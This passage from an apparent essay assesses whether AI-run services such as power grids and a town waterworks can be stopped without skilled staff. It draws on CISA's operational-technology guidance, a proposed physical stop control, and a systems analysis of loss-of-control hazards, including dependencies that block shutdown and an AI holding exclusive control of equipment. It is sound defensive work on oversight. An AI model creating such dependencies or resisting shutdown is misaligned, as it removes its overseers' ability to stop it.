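An electricity grid has no equivalent of the tank on the hill. In the black-start example, the energy in the generators' spinning parts was worth only 4 seconds of full output. If a 50 Hz grid with the same inertia suddenly loses 5% of its supply, the frequency starts to fall at

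0.05 × 50 / (2 × 4) = 0.31 Hz per second

At that rate, the frequency reaches the 49 Hz cut-off in about 3.2 seconds. Other generators can slow the fall if they have power in reserve, but nobody in a control room could diagnose the loss and choose a response in that time.

Automatic load shedding has to stop the fall in frequency. Relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers when it drops too far. If a relay and its switch take 0.2 seconds, the frequency drops by only another 0.06 Hz before the first customers are disconnected. Each relay uses only its own measurement, so it works without the AI, the control room or a data link. If a central AI chose which customers to disconnect, the frequency would drop another 0.3 Hz for each second spent waiting for its answer. The relays should therefore act on their own, and the AI can advise in advance on which blocks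 to disconnect first.

Load shedding keeps the power on for most people by cutting it off for some, and it requires equipment that keeps working correctly throughout. No passive resting state preserves the supply. If all the equipment reverted to its resting state, the generators would disconnect and the grid would lose power, which is safe for the generators but not for a patient on a ventilator at home. Even a good automatic rule can be wrong for a particular event. In the Iberian blackout, cutting off customers tended to push the voltage up when it was already too high.

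Disconnecting an AI that schedules power stations has a less sudden effect than losing a power station. The stations keep following their last instructions, and their own controls adjust output as demand changes. Suppose demand is rising by 10% an hour on a winter morning and the stations have 3% in reserve. They reach their limit after 18 minutes. An untrained person could safely disconnect the AI, but trained staff would have to take over the scheduling within those 18 minutes, so they would need to be in the control room already.

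### The guidance for industrial control

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published advice on using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the US cybersecurity agency that led the list of authors, asks the owners of essential services to do several things that bear on stopping:

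- set thresholds at which the equipment goes back to non-AI control, for example when the AI's output falls below a required standard;
- have a way to return any AI-run process to traditional automation or manual control;
- write down how to bypass or replace the AI, as part of existing safety and emergency procedures;
- limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

The guidance also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

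These measures reduce the need for operator competence by different amounts. An automatic threshold that returns the pumps to float control spares the operator from having to recognise the fault, decide what to do and act, at least for faults that the threshold can detect. Returning to manual control brings back the problem that Bainbridge described, and the guidance warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need to take over. An owner should therefore make ordinary automation the first fallback and manual control the second, although the guidance lists both without ranking them.

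Keeping a person involved doesn't reduce the competence required, because that person has to notice a bad decision in time. Even according to the guidance, problems with an AI in active control can grow before operators notice them.

The advice is sound but general. It doesn't specify how quickly a fallback must start or how long it must last, partly because safe states and procedures differ by industry. A water company could follow it in good faith and still have a fallback that works for only an hour. The advice is also voluntary. For each service, the most useful additions would be how long the fallback can last and how long skilled staff need to arrive.

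### A manual control that anyone can use

Perez proposes that the law require a physical control on any equipment that an AI agent operates. The supplier would have to fit the control and mark it clearly. Anyone present could use it to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. The control would have to work independently of the agent and of digital systems.

This removes most of the skill needed to act. It also makes the decision simpler, because the person doesn't have to choose between procedures or ask permission. Whoever is there still has to recognise the danger, and Perez accepts that the control can deal only with hazards that someone on the spot can interrupt. It would not help at a pumping station left empty at night, or against an agent moving money between distant banks. People may also walk past a button they are able to press, as has happened with escalators.

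The proposal is still worth adopting for pumps, ovens, robots and similar machines. A button should cost little compared with the equipment, and a person standing beside a machine can sometimes notice smoke or a strange noise that no sensor measures. Requiring someone to be there also provides a rough check on who is stopping the machine, which a command over the internet lacks. But a button alone doesn't make a machine safe, so the law would have to require the supplier to show what happens after someone presses it. Otherwise, the supplier could fit a button that merely cuts the power to a machine that needs power to be safe.

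Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep up a minimum service while their AI is stopped, such as maintaining water supplies. Sector rules would set the level, which for the invented town might be 50 litres of water per person per day for 48 hours. Organisations would have to arrange people and supplies in advance, which would address the follow-up that the button leaves out. Perez found no existing rule that requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

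Perez suggests a compulsory delay between the instruction and its effect for actions that nobody can undo. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a database could keep deleted records recoverable for a time. The delay gives a slow or inexperienced person more time to recognise a mistake. It has to be short or absent where waiting is dangerous, so it would suit a plan to drain a reservoir but not load shedding.

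### Dependencies that block a shutdown

A service that is easy to stop on its first day can gradually become harder to stop as other things come to rely on the AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) makes preventing this a safety requirement. The paper applies Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for identifying how interactions between parts of a system could cause accidents, to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. One of the eight hazards it lists is a set of dependencies that prevents a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

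The method turns each hazard into rules for preventing it, detecting it and recovering from it. For this hazard, the system must never create such dependencies. If it does, the company must restore its ability to shut the AI down before the AI takes any further action that affects safety. If harm has already occurred, the company must isolate the AI some other way, such as by cutting its network connection or cancelling its credentials, and then redesign the system.

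Some of the team's other findings apply well to public services. A shutdown may need the cooperation of the program that people are trying to stop. A program may also stop while it has exclusive control of some equipment, and never release it. At the waterworks, people could disconnect the AI and then find that the pumps still don't respond to anyone else's commands.

People still have to recognise a problem, decide and act, and the requirement keeps all three useful. Someone who notices a problem and wants to press the button doesn't first have to work out which hospital or factory would lose its supply. Following up is also easier because the older way of running the service still exists.

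Carlucci and colleagues derived these rules from public documents about AI companies, and they say other analysts might produce a different list. But the rule about dependencies is close to common sense and seems at least as important for a waterworks as for a software company. The rule can fail because dependencies are easy to miss. For example, staff retire and nobody replaces them, or a contractor moves the float's wiring into a cabinet that the AI's computer controls. The most reliable check is to disconnect the AI for a full day several times a year, including once at peak demand, and see what stops working. This also gives the staff practice.

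The proposals differ most in how they treat recognising and following up:

| Measure | Recognising | Deciding | Acting | Following up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic return to ordinary controls (CISA) | Replaced for faults it can measure | Replaced | Replaced | Replaced while those controls can cope |
| Return to manual control (CISA) | Replaced if a threshold triggers it | Needed | Needed | Needed continuously |
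| Manual control for anyone present (Perez) | Needed | Simpler | One simple action | Needed |
| Duty to keep a minimum service (Perez) | Needed | Needed | Needed | Planned in advance |
| No dependencies that block shutdown (Carlucci and colleagues) | Needed | Easier | Remains possible | Easier |

An AI-run service needs the first, third and fifth of these together, and a public utility needs the fourth as well.

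### Sorting AI-run services

To judge whether people can stop a particular service without skill, ask the following:

1. **What is half-finished when the AI stops?** Check the worst moment, such as a valve halfway through its travel or a batch of payments only partly sent. If stopping there would hurt someone, the AI needs a safe point to reach first, and something other than the AI has to make sure that it gets there.
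2. **What runs the service next?** Name the equipment. It should not use the AI's server, data, network or passwords, and it should start without anyone's help.
3. **How long can that equipment hold the service at an acceptable level?** Start from the worst permitted conditions, such as the lowest level allowed in the tank. Call this the holding time.
4. **How long would skilled people take to arrive and fix the problem?** Assume the event most likely to have caused the stop. A flood that disables the AI may also close the road.
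5. **Can anyone present start the stop, and does it also start by itself?** A button alone is not enough at a site that is often empty.
6. **When did the staff last run the service without the AI, and for how long?** If they never have, treat the holding time as a guess.

The third and fourth answers put the service into one of three groups.

| Group | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Can stop without skill** | The simple controls can run the service indefinitely, or losing it would hurt nobody | Office heating that returns to ordinary thermostats; film recommendations |
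| **Can stop without skill for a limited time** | The holding time is finite but comfortably longer than the time skilled people need | The town water supply in normal weather; a well-insulated cold store |
| **Cannot stop without skill** | The holding time is shorter than the time skilled people need, so they must already be on duty | An electricity grid; a robotaxi fleet whose cars wait in traffic for remote advice |

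A poor answer to any of the other questions should put the service in the last group until the owner fixes the problem.

The group can also change with the circumstances. From its minimum level, the town's tank lasts six hours at normal use, which is plenty if an engineer lives an hour away but not if a flood closes the roads for two days. If it took six hours to persuade people to cut back, the town would need 2,500 cubic metres for those hours and about 4,400 for the other 42, a reserve of nearly 7,000 in a tank that holds 5,000. The company could build a second tank or send an engineer to stay at the treatment works when a flood warning comes.
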